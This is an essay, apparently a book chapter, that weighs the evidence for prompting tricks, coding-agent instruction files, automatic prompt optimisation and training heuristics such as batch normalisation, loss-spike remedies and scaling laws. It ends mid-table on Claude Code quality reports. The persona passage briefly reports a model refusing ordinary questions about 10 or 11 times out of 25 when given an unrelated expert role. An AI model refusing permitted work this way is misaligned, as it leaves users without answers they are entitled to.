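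Some people advise offering the model money or threatening it. Sergey Brin, a co-founder of Google, has claimed that models tend to do better when threatened. Meincke, Mollick and colleagues (2025), in *I'll pay you or I'll kill you*, tested eight such additions to a plain prompt, including the promise of a trillion-dollar tip and a threat to kick a puppy. Of the 40 comparisons on GPQA Diamond across five models, five were statistically significant, while chance alone would produce about two. Some of the differences were drops in performance. Gemini 1.5 Flash did worse when the addition was an email about shutting the model down, because it often responded to the email instead of answering the question. A story about a mother with cancer produced the one notable gain, about 10 points on a set of engineering questions, but only for Gemini 2.0 Flash.

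The report also found large swings on single questions, with accuracy rising by up to 36 points or falling by up to 35. Luck could account for many of the largest swings. With 25 attempts per prompt, 36 points is a difference of nine answers. On a question that a model gets right half the time, chance produces a gap at least that large in about 1.5% of comparisons, and the experiment made nearly 12,000 comparisons across all questions, additions and models.

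*Prompt Engineering is Complicated and Contingent*, an earlier report by Meincke, Mollick and colleagues (2025), gives better evidence that such swings are real. The researchers ran each question 100 times with a prompt beginning "Please" and 100 times with one beginning "I order you". GPT-4o's accuracy on some questions differed by up to 60 points, in both directions, but the differences cancelled out over the full set. At temperature 0, the setting the researchers used, the software always picks the token with the highest score, so a very small change in the scores can turn an answer that is nearly always wrong into one that is nearly always right. Users can't easily exploit this because they would have to know in advance which wording suits which question.

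Guidance from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI suggests giving the model a role, such as "You are a world-class Python developer". *Playing Pretend* (Basil, Shapiro and colleagues, 2025) tested expert personas on six models, with 25 attempts per question, using GPQA Diamond and 300 questions in engineering, law and chemistry. The personas did not reliably improve accuracy, even when a physics expert persona was used for physics questions. The exception was Gemini 2.0 Flash, which improved with all five expert personas on the second set of questions, including by 8.9 points with the engineer persona. The same personas did not help its successor, Gemini 2.5 Flash. That model gained 9.8 points on GPQA Diamond when told to act as a young child, and it refused to answer about 10 or 11 times out of 25 when given the role of an expert in an unrelated field. Because results varied so much between models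 and personas, testing one persona on one model could be misleading. The experiment measured only factual accuracy, so a persona may still be a good way to set the tone of an answer.

### Instruction files for coding agents

Much of the work people now give to models differs from exam questions. A coding agent is a language model connected to software that lets it read and edit a project's files and run commands. Many programmers write standing instructions for such agents in a file called AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md, which the software adds to the prompt in every session. *On the Impact of AGENTS.md Files* (Lulla, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that more than 60,000 projects had an AGENTS.md file by early 2026.

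*Evaluating AGENTS.md*, a 2026 study from ETH Zurich, tested whether these files help. The researchers ran several agents with and without them on SWE-bench Lite, an established set of real problems from popular software projects, and on 138 new tasks from less popular projects whose developers had written such a file. An agent succeeded if its code passed the project's tests. Files written by a language model slightly lowered the success rate, and files written by developers slightly raised it, but neither difference was significant. Using a file raised costs by over 20% on average.

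The first version of *Evaluating AGENTS.md* claimed that context files tend to reduce success. A later abstract reported "no improvement" instead, but by then the stronger claim had reached programmers. Osmani (2026), in *Stop Using /init for AGENTS.md*, told them that automatically generated files hurt performance, and cited a drop of 2% to 3%. Experienced researchers had read more into a small difference than it could support, as a user does when she treats 14 fixes and 6 breaks as proof.

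The agents did follow the instructions. When a file mentioned uv, a tool for managing Python packages, they ran it 1.6 times per task on average, compared with fewer than 0.01 times when it did not. They also ran more tests and read more files, which accounts for much of the extra cost. But they did not find the relevant code any sooner when a file described the project's layout. Osmani argues that agents can discover most of this for themselves. He cites another experiment in the ETH study, in which the generated files raised success by 2.7% after the researchers deleted the projects' other documentation. His explanation is plausible, but a difference that small is weak support for it.

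Lulla and colleagues got a more favourable result when they measured running time and token use. They had OpenAI's Codex make 124 small code changes from ten projects, with and without each project's AGENTS.md. With the file, the median running time fell from 98.6 to 70.3 seconds, a drop of 28.6%, and the median number of tokens the agent wrote fell by 16.6%. They looked over 50 results to make sure the agent had made a real attempt, but did not measure whether the code was correct. Their results therefore don't contradict the ETH study's findings on success, but the two studies do conflict on effort, since the ETH agents took more steps with the files and Codex finished sooner. The tasks may explain this, because Lulla and colleagues used only changes of at most 100 lines.

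Khatri (2026), in *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?*, tried to resolve the conflict by running Claude Code and Codex on up to 17 tasks, three times each under every condition. Claude Code succeeded 56% of the time with the whole file in the prompt and 53% without it, while Codex succeeded 57% of the time with it and 59% without it. By Khatri's own simulations, an experiment this small would miss a true 30-point effect 43% of the time, and reliably detecting a 10-point effect would take 120 to 200 tasks. Repeating the same 17 tasks more often would help little, because it wouldn't show how the file affects other tasks.

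The study suggests one way a file can save time. A project's AGENTS.md warned that the full set of tests takes over 20 minutes. With the warning, Claude Code ran the full set 2.44 times per attempt instead of 3.67 and finished about 23% sooner. The comparison covers only five tasks, and Khatri describes it as exploratory.

According to *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026), an experiment may find no improvement because the average effect is small, because good and bad effects cancel out, or because the experiment is too small to detect an effect. Cancelling seems quite likely for a file that mixes a useful warning with ten lines of information the agent already has. *The Role of Agentic Instruction Categories for Code Generation* (2026) makes a related criticism of Lulla and colleagues, who treated the whole file as one thing. An ablation, which removes one component at a time and measures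 what changes, can separate the effects of individual lines. The ETH researchers removed whole categories of instruction from the generated files, and the results did not change. The effect of a single line is probably smaller still, so a developer would need hundreds of tasks to measure it.

Few teams will do that for every line, but the 20% rise in cost gives them less reason to keep doubtful ones. In an agent's prompt, an instruction that doesn't help may still make the agent run more tests.

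### Letting a program search

Since testing prompts by hand is slow, researchers have automated it. Most automatic methods repeat the same loop:

1. **Propose.** A language model writes new candidate prompts, usually after seeing earlier ones.
2. **Score.** A program runs each candidate on tasks with known answers and records how many it gets right.
3. **Select.** The program keeps the best candidates and discards the rest.
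4. **Repeat.** The next round starts from the survivors, until the budget runs out.

OPRO, which Yang and colleagues at Google DeepMind introduced in 2023, follows this loop closely. At each step, one model receives the 20 best instructions so far, sorted from worst to best with their scores, along with three sample problems. It writes eight new instructions. A second model, whose performance the researchers want to improve, then tries each new instruction on a fixed sample of problems. For school maths, the sample held about 260 problems, 3.5% of the available training set, and a run could last 200 steps.

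The search found instructions that a person might not have thought of, and the scores are hard to predict from the meaning of the words. These are some results for PaLM 2-L on the 1,319 problems in the test set:

| Instruction | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| None | 34.0% |
| "Let's work together to solve this problem step by step." | 49.4% |
| "Let's solve the problem together." | 60.5% |
| "Let's think step by step." | 71.8% |
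| "Break this down." | 79.9% |
| "Take a deep breath and work on this problem step-by-step." | 80.2% |

The second instruction in the table combines the third and the fourth, yet it did much worse than either. A model doesn't breathe, so "take a deep breath" can't help it the way it might help a nervous student. The phrase may help because it appears near careful explanations in the training data, but Yang and colleagues did not test this. "Break this down" did almost as well without mentioning breathing.

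*DSPy* (2023) extends automatic search to programs that call a language model several times, for example once to write a search query and again to answer from the results. The programmer describes each step's input and intended output. A compiler then generates the prompts and improves them against a score the programmer has chosen. In the DSPy experiments, simple programs compiled this way did better than systems with handwritten prompts, and they made smaller models more useful.

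OPRO's proposing model sees only scores, which show that an instruction failed but little about how. GEPA (Agrawal, Tan and colleagues, 2025) instead runs a prompt on a few tasks and records everything the model wrote, together with any feedback, such as a code error message. A language model reads this record, suggests what went wrong, and rewrites the prompt. If the new version does better on the same tasks, GEPA scores it on a separate selection set.

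GEPA also develops prompts other than the one with the highest average score. Suppose one prompt does best on algebra problems and another on geometry. GEPA keeps both, even if the first has a better overall score, and picks which to develop at random, favouring prompts that are best on many tasks. A later prompt can then combine an approach that has a mediocre average with something better.

Agrawal and colleagues compared GEPA with GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning that changes the model's weights. Across six tasks, GEPA outperformed GRPO by 6% on average and by up to 20%, using up to 35 times fewer attempts at the tasks. It also beat MIPROv2, an earlier prompt optimiser, by more than 10%. GEPA's developers ran these comparisons themselves, on two fairly small models, Qwen3 8B and GPT-4.1 Mini.

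GEPA's prompts are longer than OPRO's and look more sensible. A question-answering system uses one of them to write its second search query. That prompt began as a single sentence and grew into a page of advice, including a list of "lessons" about finding information that the first search missed. It also includes, alongside general rules, a specific example about the population of the Madeira archipelago in 2011, which looks like a leftover from a training question. GEPA keeps a prompt because of its score and never checks whether the lessons produced that score, so the advice is unproven even when it reads like an explanation.

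### What a search leaves to people, and how it overfits

An automatic search replaces guesswork about wording and removes one source of false belief, because it tests every candidate in a run on comparable tasks and records its score. People still have to choose the tasks, supply correct answers and write the scoring rule. Mistakes in these may do more harm than before, because the search favors prompts that score well because of them. If the rule accepts "sport" and rejects "athletics", the search will find a prompt that produces "sport" and report a large gain.

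The search can also overfit by choosing a prompt that suits the tasks used for scoring but does worse on others. This happens for the same reason as with the ten equally good prompts, but on a larger scale. If a prompt's true accuracy is 70%, its score on 260 problems is typically off by about 2.8 points. If 100 such prompts had independent errors, the best score among them would be about 7 points too high on average. Prompts scored on the same problems have partly shared errors, so the real inflation is smaller, but it grows with the number of candidates, and an OPRO run can try 1,600.

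Yang and colleagues' results for text-bison, another Google model, show a search improving scores less on new problems than in training. The search began with no instruction, which scored 57.1% on the training sample and 56.8% on the test set, so the two were about equally hard. By step 29 it had found a chatty paragraph beginning "I'm always down for solving a math word problem together", which scored 70.1% in training. The best test score that the paper lists for this pair of models is 64.4%, for a different instruction, and "Let's think step by step" scored the same without any search. Most of the 13-point gain in training carried over to new problems, but almost 6 points of it did not.

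The usual protection is to divide the tasks into three sets. The search uses the first to generate candidate prompts and the second to choose between them, and researchers use the third, the test set, only once, at the end. If they then choose a prompt by its test score, the test set becomes part of the search and its scores rise for the same reason as before. Yang and colleagues did some of this when they listed, for each pair of models, the instruction with the highest test score. Such luck would normally add 2 or 3 points on 1,319 problems, so it can't explain the 8.4 points between "Take a deep breath" and "Let's think step by step", but it could easily explain the order of the top two instructions in the table, which differ by 0.3 points.

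A prompt can also do well on a held-out test set and fail elsewhere, because the test tasks usually come from the same source as the training tasks. Osmani describes an experiment in which the company Arize AI used an automatic search to write instructions for a coding agent. Accuracy rose by 10.87% when the search had learned from earlier problems in the same project, and by 5.19% when the test problems came from different projects. Some of what the search learned was evidently specific to one project, which is fine if the agent will only work on that project. Yang and colleagues tested their maths instructions on two other sets of maths problems, and the instructions again beat the standard phrases.

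Prompts transfer less dependably between models. A longer phrase about working "in a step by step way to be sure we have the right answer" scored 13 points below "Let's think step by step" on PaLM 2-L, but 1.2 points above it on text-bison.

### Prompt engineering and prompt science

Many researchers look down on prompting because much of it consists of unexplained tricks that work for one model. Holtzman and Tan (2025), in *Prompting as Scientific Inquiry*, reply that the name covers two activities. Prompt engineering is the search for the best prompt for a particular model, task and dataset, often by brute force and without trying to understand why it works. Prompt science is the use of prompts to discover and confirm regularities in what models do, and its claims must be ones that a test could prove false. One such claim, they say, is that adding "let's think step by step" improves accuracy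 on maths benchmarks.

The claim in this example also doesn't specify which models it covers. The measured effect ranges from a gain of 38 points on PaLM 2-L to a loss of 3 on Gemini 2.5 Flash, although the second figure comes from science questions. Holtzman and Tan themselves describe a likely reason for the decline, that developers adopted the idea and trained newer models to reason in steps without being told. If the claim named its models and tasks, it would stay true of them even after changes in models had made the general version bad advice.

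The distinction also describes what people do with their results better than it describes their methods. OPRO is prompt engineering by this definition, since it looks for a high score without explaining it. But when Yang and colleagues tried the winning instructions on new sets of problems, they were testing a regularity. The Wharton reports are prompt science even though their main achievement was refuting popular claims.

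Holtzman and Tan disagree with critics who say that discoveries made by prompting won't carry over between models. They argue that the most important ones have, such as putting worked examples in the prompt, and that trying a technique on several models is a good way to separate general effects from the quirks of a single model. The Wharton results support the second point. The story about the mother with cancer and the engineering persona both seemed to work on Gemini 2.0 Flash but failed when the researchers tried other models.

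Their answer to the charge of "prompt hacking", or adjusting the prompt until a benchmark score looks good, is weaker. They argue that a model only does anything in combination with a prompt, so a better score from a better prompt is a real ability of the combined system, and that the true problem is that people optimise their prompts too little. This is right only if the better score carries over to new tasks. Part of the gain the search found with text-bison was luck, and more optimisation against the same 260 problems would have made the training score even less reliable.

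Holtzman and Tan are more convincing when they describe how prompts can test an explanation. One of their examples is the shift cipher, which replaces each letter with the one a fixed number of places further along the alphabet. McCoy and colleagues found in 2024 that a language model could handle shifts of 1, 3 and 13, which are common on the internet, but did much worse with other shifts. A model that had learned the general rule should handle a shift of 8 about as well as a shift of 3. The experiment therefore suggests that the model had not learned the rule, and that its success depended on how often each shift appeared in the training data. The researchers tested this by varying one number in a prompt, but the result doesn't show what the model computes when it gets a shift of 3 right.

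## Training recipes and rules of thumb

Trying a new prompt takes seconds, but trying a new way of training a large model can take months and a great many computers. Developers therefore test most choices on small models, copy others from earlier runs that went well, and rely on the results holding at full size. Some settings in the resulting recipe have a well-tested explanation, others have none, and at least one became standard with an explanation that turned out to be wrong.

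### A gain without an explanation

Shazeer (2020), in *GLU Variants Improve Transformer*, tested small changes to the feed-forward layer of the transformer, the architecture behind most current language models. The standard layer multiplies its input by a table of weights, applies a fixed formula called an activation function, and multiplies the results by a second table. A common activation function, ReLU, replaces negative numbers with zero. Shazeer's versions compute two sets of numbers from the same input, usually apply an activation function to one set, and multiply the two sets together pair by pair. One set then acts as a gate that controls how much of the other gets through. A gated layer needs a third table of weights, so Shazeer made each table a third smaller to keep the comparison fair.

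After 524,288 training steps, the loss on text the model had not seen was 1.677 with ReLU and 1.636 with a gated version called SwiGLU. Luck is unlikely to explain the gap, because when Shazeer trained each version four times for a shorter period, the two differed by 0.053, while runs of the same version typically differed by 0.01 or less. He offered no explanation for the improvement and attributed it, "as all else, to divine benevolence".

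This was parameter variation, as with Durand and Lesley's propellers. A larger comparison, *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?* (2021), again found a lower loss with gated layers than with the standard transformer, while two other activation functions, ELU and SeLU, made the loss worse. Developers now use SwiGLU in some of the largest models. *The Devil is in the Condition Numbers* (2026) says the reasons for the gain "remain poorly understood" and proposes an explanation based on how gates affect the course of training.

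### Batch normalisation and its wrong explanation

*Batch Normalization* (Ioffe and Szegedy, 2015) gives a reason for its technique. Networks train on examples in batches. For each neuron, batch normalisation subtracts the mean of the values across the batch and divides by their standard deviation. The values 2, 4, 6 and 8, for example, become about −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34. The network then scales and shifts the result by two learned numbers, so that the layer can still produce whatever range it needs. With batch normalisation, an image-recognition network reached the same accuracy in 14 times fewer training steps.

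Ioffe and Szegedy reasoned that each layer has to keep adjusting to new inputs while it learns, because the layers before it change at every training step. They called this problem internal covariate shift and expected batch normalisation to reduce it by holding the mean and spread of each layer's inputs steady. Most researchers accepted this explanation, but the technique's success did not test it, because batch normalisation might have sped up training for some other reason.

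In *How Does Batch Normalization Help Optimization?* (2018), Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues tested whether batch normalisation helps by keeping the inputs to each layer stable. They trained an image-recognition network on a standard set of small pictures in three ways: without batch normalisation, with it, and with it plus random noise after each normalised layer. The mean and spread of the noise changed at every step, which made the inputs to later layers less stable than in the network without batch normalisation. If stable inputs were the reason for the benefit, the noise should have removed most of it. But the noisy network trained almost as well as the one with ordinary batch normalisation, and much better than the one without. The same amount of noise stopped the network without batch normalisation from training at all, so the noise was not too weak to matter.

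The mean and spread may be the wrong things to measure, so Santurkar and colleagues also tried a broader definition of internal covariate shift. They calculated how a layer's weights should change, updated all the earlier layers, and calculated it again. The difference between the two results measures how much the updates to the earlier layers altered the layer's task. By this measure, networks with batch normalisation had as much internal covariate shift as networks without it, and often more.

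One explanation is that batch normalisation makes the loss smoother. A step of gradient descent is only useful if the slope of the loss stays similar along the way. Without batch normalisation, the slope changed far more over a single step, nearly 100 times as much early in training. A more stable slope allows larger steps, which speed up training. Other kinds of normalisation, which don't keep the inputs stable, also smoothed the loss and sped up training about as much.

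The evidence against the old explanation of batch normalisation, that it works by stabilising layer inputs, is stronger than the evidence for the new one, that it works by smoothing the loss. Santurkar and colleagues found that the benefit remained when they removed the stability, but they did not test whether it would disappear without the smoothness. Believing the wrong explanation did not hurt developers who only used batch normalisation, but a researcher who tried to improve it by making the inputs even more stable would have been working on the wrong problem.

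### Loss spikes

In a large pretraining run, the loss normally falls slowly, but sometimes it jumps within a few steps. Some of these loss spikes pass by themselves, while others leave the model badly damaged. Chowdhery and colleagues described about 20 spikes in their 2022 report on PaLM, a Google model with 540 billion parameters. Each time, the team restarted training from a checkpoint (a saved copy of the model) about 100 steps before the spike and skipped roughly 200 to 500 batches of data, including those just before and during the spike. The loss did not spike at that point again.

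To test whether the skipped batches contained bad data, the team started from a different, earlier checkpoint and trained on the batches from around a spike. No spike occurred, so the original spike required a particular combination of data and weights. Skipping the batches broke up that combination, which explains how the remedy could work although nobody knew the mechanism.

Later developers have applied the same insight differently. When a spike occurs, the Ling team, in *Every FLOP Counts* (2025), discards the update and feeds the same data back in at a random later point, which would be a poor idea if the data were at fault. But skipping may only delay the spikes. *The Role of Quantization in Loss Spikes* (2026) reports an experiment on a small model in which the researchers skipped any batch with an unusually high loss and restored an earlier state of the optimiser, the procedure that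 turns gradients into changes to the weights. The spikes came back, and the researchers concluded that the weights and the optimiser had already become unstable and that individual batches did not trigger the spikes.

Developers can identify the causes of some spikes. *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) traces two at the very beginning of a run to text with very little variety, such as a single token repeated throughout. In *COPUS* (2026), the clearest spikes came when the training program switched to larger batches. Adam, a widely used optimiser, sets the size of its steps partly by a running average of past squared gradients. After the switch this average was out of date, so the steps were too large until it adjusted. *Adaptive Preconditioners Trigger Loss Spikes in Adam* (2025) attributes spikes in general to the same average, and found fewer of them when the average adapted faster.

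A loss spike can have several causes, and a remedy that works for one may fail for another. *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* (2026) still lists the cause of spikes in large pretraining runs as an open problem. Meanwhile, developers return to an earlier checkpoint and resume training. *K2-Horizon* (2026) describes the training of a 375-billion-parameter model whose monitoring software restarted the run from the latest checkpoint after a spike. The software restarted from the checkpoint at step 200,500 more than 40 times, and the run got past that stretch only after engineers went back to step 200,000. Over the whole run, engineers went back to an older checkpoint in this way 40 times.

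### A limit on attention scores

The Chinese company Moonshot AI took a more targeted approach with Kimi K2, a model with about a trillion parameters. The approach, described in *Kimi K2* (2025), concerns the attention scores inside a transformer. To set how much information one token takes from another, the network computes a list of numbers called a query from the first token and a list called a key from the second, then multiplies them to get a score. Many units called attention heads do this in parallel.

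Moonshot wanted to use Muon, an optimiser that gets more out of each training token than the usual one. In a trial run with a smaller model, however, the highest attention scores soon passed 1,000, a level that usually leads to spikes. The team's remedy, QK-Clip, checks every head after each update. If a head's highest score S is above 100, it multiplies the weights that produce the queries and those that produce the keys by √(100/S). For a head that has reached 400, this factor is √0.25, or 0.5. Halving both the queries and the keys cuts every score to a quarter, so the highest returns to 100. (Part of the real network needs a slightly different rule.)

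Kimi K2 then trained on 15.5 trillion tokens without a single spike. About 12.7% of the heads reached the limit during the first 70,000 steps, and none did afterwards. The PaLM team had acted after each spike. Moonshot instead found a quantity that grew before training became unstable, and limited it. To check for side effects, it trained two small models, one with a limit of only 30 and one with no limit, and found almost no difference in loss.

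Moonshot did not train a second Kimi K2 without the limit, so we can't tell from its one smooth run how many spikes the limit prevented. *DriveZero* (2026) compared training with and without clipping on a much different model, part of a self-driving system, and found spikes only in the run without clipping. In *Musec*'s (2026) tests on small language models, however, Muon with clipping still oscillated at a high learning rate (the setting for the size of each step), and some runs failed to converge.

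The number 100 is a rule of thumb. According to *MUON-RT Reusing the Teacher's Trajectory for Momentum-Free Muon for LLM Self-Distillation* (2026), scores in Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct reached about 4,800 and stayed near that level through further training, so high scores are evidently not harmful in every model. Moonshot's explanation of why Muon makes scores grow is only a hypothesis, but the team had good evidence that growing scores lead to spikes, and that was enough to design a useful fix.

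The Chinese company DeepSeek had more trouble with its next large model. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports that the spikes kept recurring after the team went back to a checkpoint. The team found two remedies by experiment. One was to stop updating the router, which chooses which of the model's many subnetworks process each token, in step with the rest of the network. The other was to keep certain numbers inside SwiGLU, the gated function that Shazeer could not explain, between −10 and 10. *DeepSeek V4*, an outside analysis, quotes the team's admission that the theory behind these remedies "remains an open question".

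### Scaling laws

Developers also need to decide how large a model to train and on how much data, and they cannot find out by training several at full size. They use scaling laws, which are formulas fitted to many small runs. The best known comes from a 2022 study by Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind, who trained more than 400 models. It is often called the Chinchilla law, after the model they built with it:

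L(N, D) = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

L is the loss at the end of pretraining, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss that would remain with unlimited model size and data, since nobody can predict every next word. A/N^a is the extra loss from limited model size, and B/D^b is the extra loss from limited data. A and B set how large these extra losses are, and the exponents a and b set how quickly they shrink as N and D grow. All five constants come from fitting the formula to measured losses.

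Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, reconstructed 240 of the data points from a published chart and fitted the formula again. They got E = 1.8172, A = 482.01, B = 2085.43, a = 0.3478 and b = 0.3658. Chinchilla has 70 billion parameters and trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, so the predicted loss is

1.8172 + 482.01/(7 × 10¹⁰)^0.3478 + 2085.43/(1.4 × 10¹²)^0.3658 = 1.8172 + 0.0815 + 0.0752 ≈ 1.974.

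This loss corresponds to giving the correct next token a typical probability of about 14%. The same formula shows why Chinchilla was a good design. DeepMind's earlier model Gopher had four times as many parameters but trained on only 300 billion tokens, which took a similar amount of computation. The formula predicts a loss of 2.000 for Gopher, because the shortage of data raises the loss more than the extra parameters lower it. Chinchilla did beat Gopher on most tests, so the formula extrapolated successfully from a fit whose largest models had around 16 billion parameters and trained on at most 500 billion tokens.

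The law also shows how easily a fit can go wrong. Hoffmann and colleagues used three methods to find the best balance of model size and data. Two supported about 20 tokens per parameter, the ratio used for Chinchilla, but the constants from the third implied about 70. Besiroglu and colleagues found that the fitting program had stopped too early. The published paper had also rounded b from 0.2849 to 0.28, which changes the data term by about 13%. The constants Besiroglu and colleagues estimated give a ratio of about 20, in line with the other two methods. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) later confirmed that the original advice holds under various changes to the analysis.

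There is no agreed explanation for why the loss follows such a simple formula. Michaud and colleagues propose that a network learns many separate skills, starting with those the training text requires most often. If a few skills are very common and most are rare, in the right proportions, the loss falls as the formula describes. Other researchers derive similar curves from different assumptions, so a good fit isn't enough to show which explanation is right. Without an accepted mechanism, it is also hard to predict when the constants will change. Besiroglu and colleagues mention a study that found fewer tokens per parameter worked better with higher-quality data.

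Developers find scaling laws useful anyway. OpenAI reported in 2023 that it had accurately predicted GPT-4's final loss from models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of the computation. Moonshot used small runs to choose the number of attention heads in Kimi K2. Doubling the heads lowered the loss by only 0.5% to 1.2% but would have raised the computation needed to run the model on long texts by 83%, so the team kept the smaller number.

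Scaling formulas become less accurate further from the runs used to fit them. In one comparison in *Skaling* (2026), the Chinchilla formula's error was about three times as large for the most distant runs as for runs within the fitted range. A new formula roughly halved the error within the range but was hardly better for the most distant runs. It did much better there when fitted to a different selection of runs. A close fit to existing results is therefore weak evidence that a formula will be accurate for a model many times larger.

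Users care about whether a model can do a particular task, which may be hard to predict even when the loss can be predicted well. Suppose a task requires 20 tokens in a row to be right. If a model gets each token right 90% of the time, independently of the others, it completes the task 12% of the time. At 95% per token it succeeds 36% of the time, and at 99% it succeeds 82% of the time. So a smooth improvement in per-token accuracy can look like a sudden new ability. The loss is also an average over all kinds of text, so it can fall while performance on one kind of problem stays the same.

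Attempts to fit scaling laws directly to task scores have had mixed results. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (2025), Lourie, Hu and Cho re-examined existing data and found predictable scaling in only 39% of cases. On other tasks, scores jumped, fluctuated or got worse as models grew. Seemingly harmless changes to the experiment could completely change the trend, much as a change in formatting could reverse the ranking of two models in Sclar and colleagues' tests. A developer can therefore be fairly confident of the loss a larger model will reach without knowing which tasks it will be able to do.

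### The alchemy dispute

In December 2017 Ali Rahimi, a researcher at Google, accepted an award at machine learning's main conference for a paper he had written with Ben Recht ten years earlier. In his speech, he said the field had become alchemy. Alchemists made advances in metallurgy and glass-making, he said, but they also believed they could turn other metals into gold. He thought this way of working was good enough for photo-sharing services, but he wanted systems that affect health care or public debate to rest on more rigorous knowledge. One of his examples was batch normalisation, which people said worked by reducing internal covariate shift, without good evidence. He asked researchers for more simple experiments and simple theorems.

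Yann LeCun, who then led AI research at Facebook, replied that the comparison was insulting and, more importantly, wrong. He argued that useful inventions have usually come before the theory that explains them, as the steam engine came before thermodynamics. He also thought Rahimi's attitude was dangerous, because researchers had once neglected neural networks for over a decade when the theory was weak, even though the networks worked well in practice.

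Rahimi was right about batch normalisation. Less than a year after his speech, Santurkar and colleagues showed that the standard explanation was wrong, using the kind of simple experiment he had asked for. The experiment didn't require a general theory of neural networks, and someone could have run it in 2015. But the episode also supports LeCun's position, because batch normalisation sped up training all along. Developers who refused to use it, or Shazeer's gated layers, until someone explained why they worked would have given up a large benefit.

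LeCun's historical argument is weaker as a reply to Rahimi, who had not told anyone to stop building. Theory followed the steam engine, but that doesn't show how long it will take here or what people will lose in the meantime. Loss spikes give some idea of what they lose. The PaLM team's remedy worked well enough for PaLM, but DeepSeek found that going back to a checkpoint was not enough, and the K2-Horizon run repeated the same few steps dozens of times. The most useful work on spikes falls between the two positions. The PaLM team's test of the skipped data and Moonshot's measurements of attention scores each ruled out or supported a particular cause without a full theory.

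In *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) see the beginnings of a mathematical theory of how networks change during training, which they call learning mechanics. Part of their evidence is that researchers can completely solve the mathematics of some simplified networks. They also point to methods for choosing settings on a small model and carrying them over to a large one, which already save developers some trial and error. They acknowledge that developers still discover most training methods by trial and error, and that theory plays little part in developers' daily work.

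Simon and colleagues base their case partly on scaling laws, which they compare with Kepler's laws of planetary motion and Boyle's law of gases. The comparison is fair, but Kepler described the orbits of the planets decades before Newton explained them, and the Chinchilla law still lacks that kind of explanation. Developers have to measure its exponents rather than calculate them, and Simon and colleagues list predicting scaling laws among the open problems.

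Simon and colleagues expect even a successful theory of this kind to deal mainly in averages, such as the loss of a whole model, much as a theory of gases gives the pressure without following each molecule. A developer might use it to avoid loss spikes or choose a learning rate without a search, but it would probably not explain why the office worker's model took a date from the wrong sentence.

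## Tracing a fault without reading the mechanism

The office worker can narrow down the cause of her wrong dates by experiment, without a theory of deep learning. Programmers call this debugging. In ordinary software, an engineer can read the code until she finds the faulty instruction. With a learned system, she has to change the inputs, the prompt, the version or the training data and see how that affects the fault.

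### From a complaint to a suspect

The first step is to reproduce the fault by running the failing email many times under the original conditions and counting the wrong dates. This gives a baseline failure rate for judging later changes. A few runs can miss the fault. If the model gets the date wrong 10% of the time, ten runs will all be right about 35% of the time, and it takes 29 runs to bring that chance below 5%. An engineer who tests on a different version from the user's may never see the fault.

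Next, the office worker can use her records to find where the fault is most common. Suppose that 9 of her 12 wrong dates came from the 30 emails that mention several meetings. The error rate is then 30% for those emails and under 2% for the other 170. She should compare rates instead of counts, because a group with most of the errors may simply contain most of the emails. Even a large difference in rates doesn't establish the cause, since emails that mention several meetings are probably also longer, and their length could be causing the errors.

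To separate the two explanations, she can build pairs of inputs that differ in one respect. She takes an email that mentions two meetings and replaces the sentence about the second with an equally long sentence about parking. If the errors stop, the email's length was not the problem. An edit can change more than she intended, and Sclar and colleagues found that even punctuation can affect accuracy. She therefore needs many pairs, preferably with different replacement sentences.

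An ablation tests the system around the model by removing one line of the prompt, one tool or one attached document at a time. This can miss components that do the same job. If the prompt contains two instructions to be brief, deleting only one may change nothing, and the tester may wrongly conclude that neither matters. A prompt with 30 lines has 435 possible pairs of lines, so hardly anyone tests them all.

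If the fault is new, she can run the same emails on the old and new versions. When many changes separate the two, engineers test the version halfway between them and keep halving the range, so about ten tests can find one change among 1,000. The method works well when a single change caused the whole fault and each test has a clear result. Customers of a commercial model often can't use this method because the company has withdrawn the old version.

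The people who trained the model can also search the training data for examples that resemble the fault, or check whether the rewards favoured it. Either finding would suggest a possible cause. To confirm it, they would have to retrain the model without the suspected data or reward, which is usually too expensive for a large model.

### Different answers at temperature zero

Setting the temperature to 0 doesn't reliably remove the need for repeated runs. It eliminates the random draw, but the same prompt often still gets different answers. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, which the AI company Thinking Machines published in September 2025, explains why.

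The usual explanation started from rounding. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so the order of additions can change a sum. For example, a computer can evaluate (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ as 0 but 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) as 0.1. Most language models run on graphics processors, which do many calculations at once, and people assumed that the order of additions depended on which calculation finished first.

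Thinking Machines tested this assumption by multiplying the same two tables of numbers 1,000 times on a graphics processor. Every result was identical, even though the processor was rounding and doing many calculations at once. Rounding was part of the explanation, but the order in which the parallel calculations finished was not, because the software that produces a model's answers normally fixes the order of its additions in advance.

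The order in which the server adds numbers depends on how many requests it is handling together. Servers group requests from different users into batches to save time, and the software splits up its sums differently for large and small batches. A user's answer can therefore change depending on how many other people are using the service.

The researchers gave a large Qwen model the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0 and got 80 different answers, all identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". The two continuations presumably had nearly equal scores, so a tiny rounding difference could decide between them. After the researchers rewrote the software so that batch size no longer affected the order of additions, all 1,000 answers were the same. The improved version was slower, taking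 42 seconds instead of 26 in a separate test with a smaller model.

The fault disappeared when the researchers removed the suspected cause, which is strong evidence that they had identified it correctly. They didn't need to know how the model stores facts about Feynman. Users of an ordinary service should still treat an answer at temperature 0 as one of several possible samples. Even on the rewritten software, repeating a prompt would only show that the model gives the same answer to that exact wording.

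### Three changes that looked like one decline

In March and April 2026, many programmers complained that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had got worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the complaints to three changes in the product around the models:

| Change | In effect | Models | What users noticed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower default reasoning effort | 4 March to 7 April | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 | Less intelligent answers |
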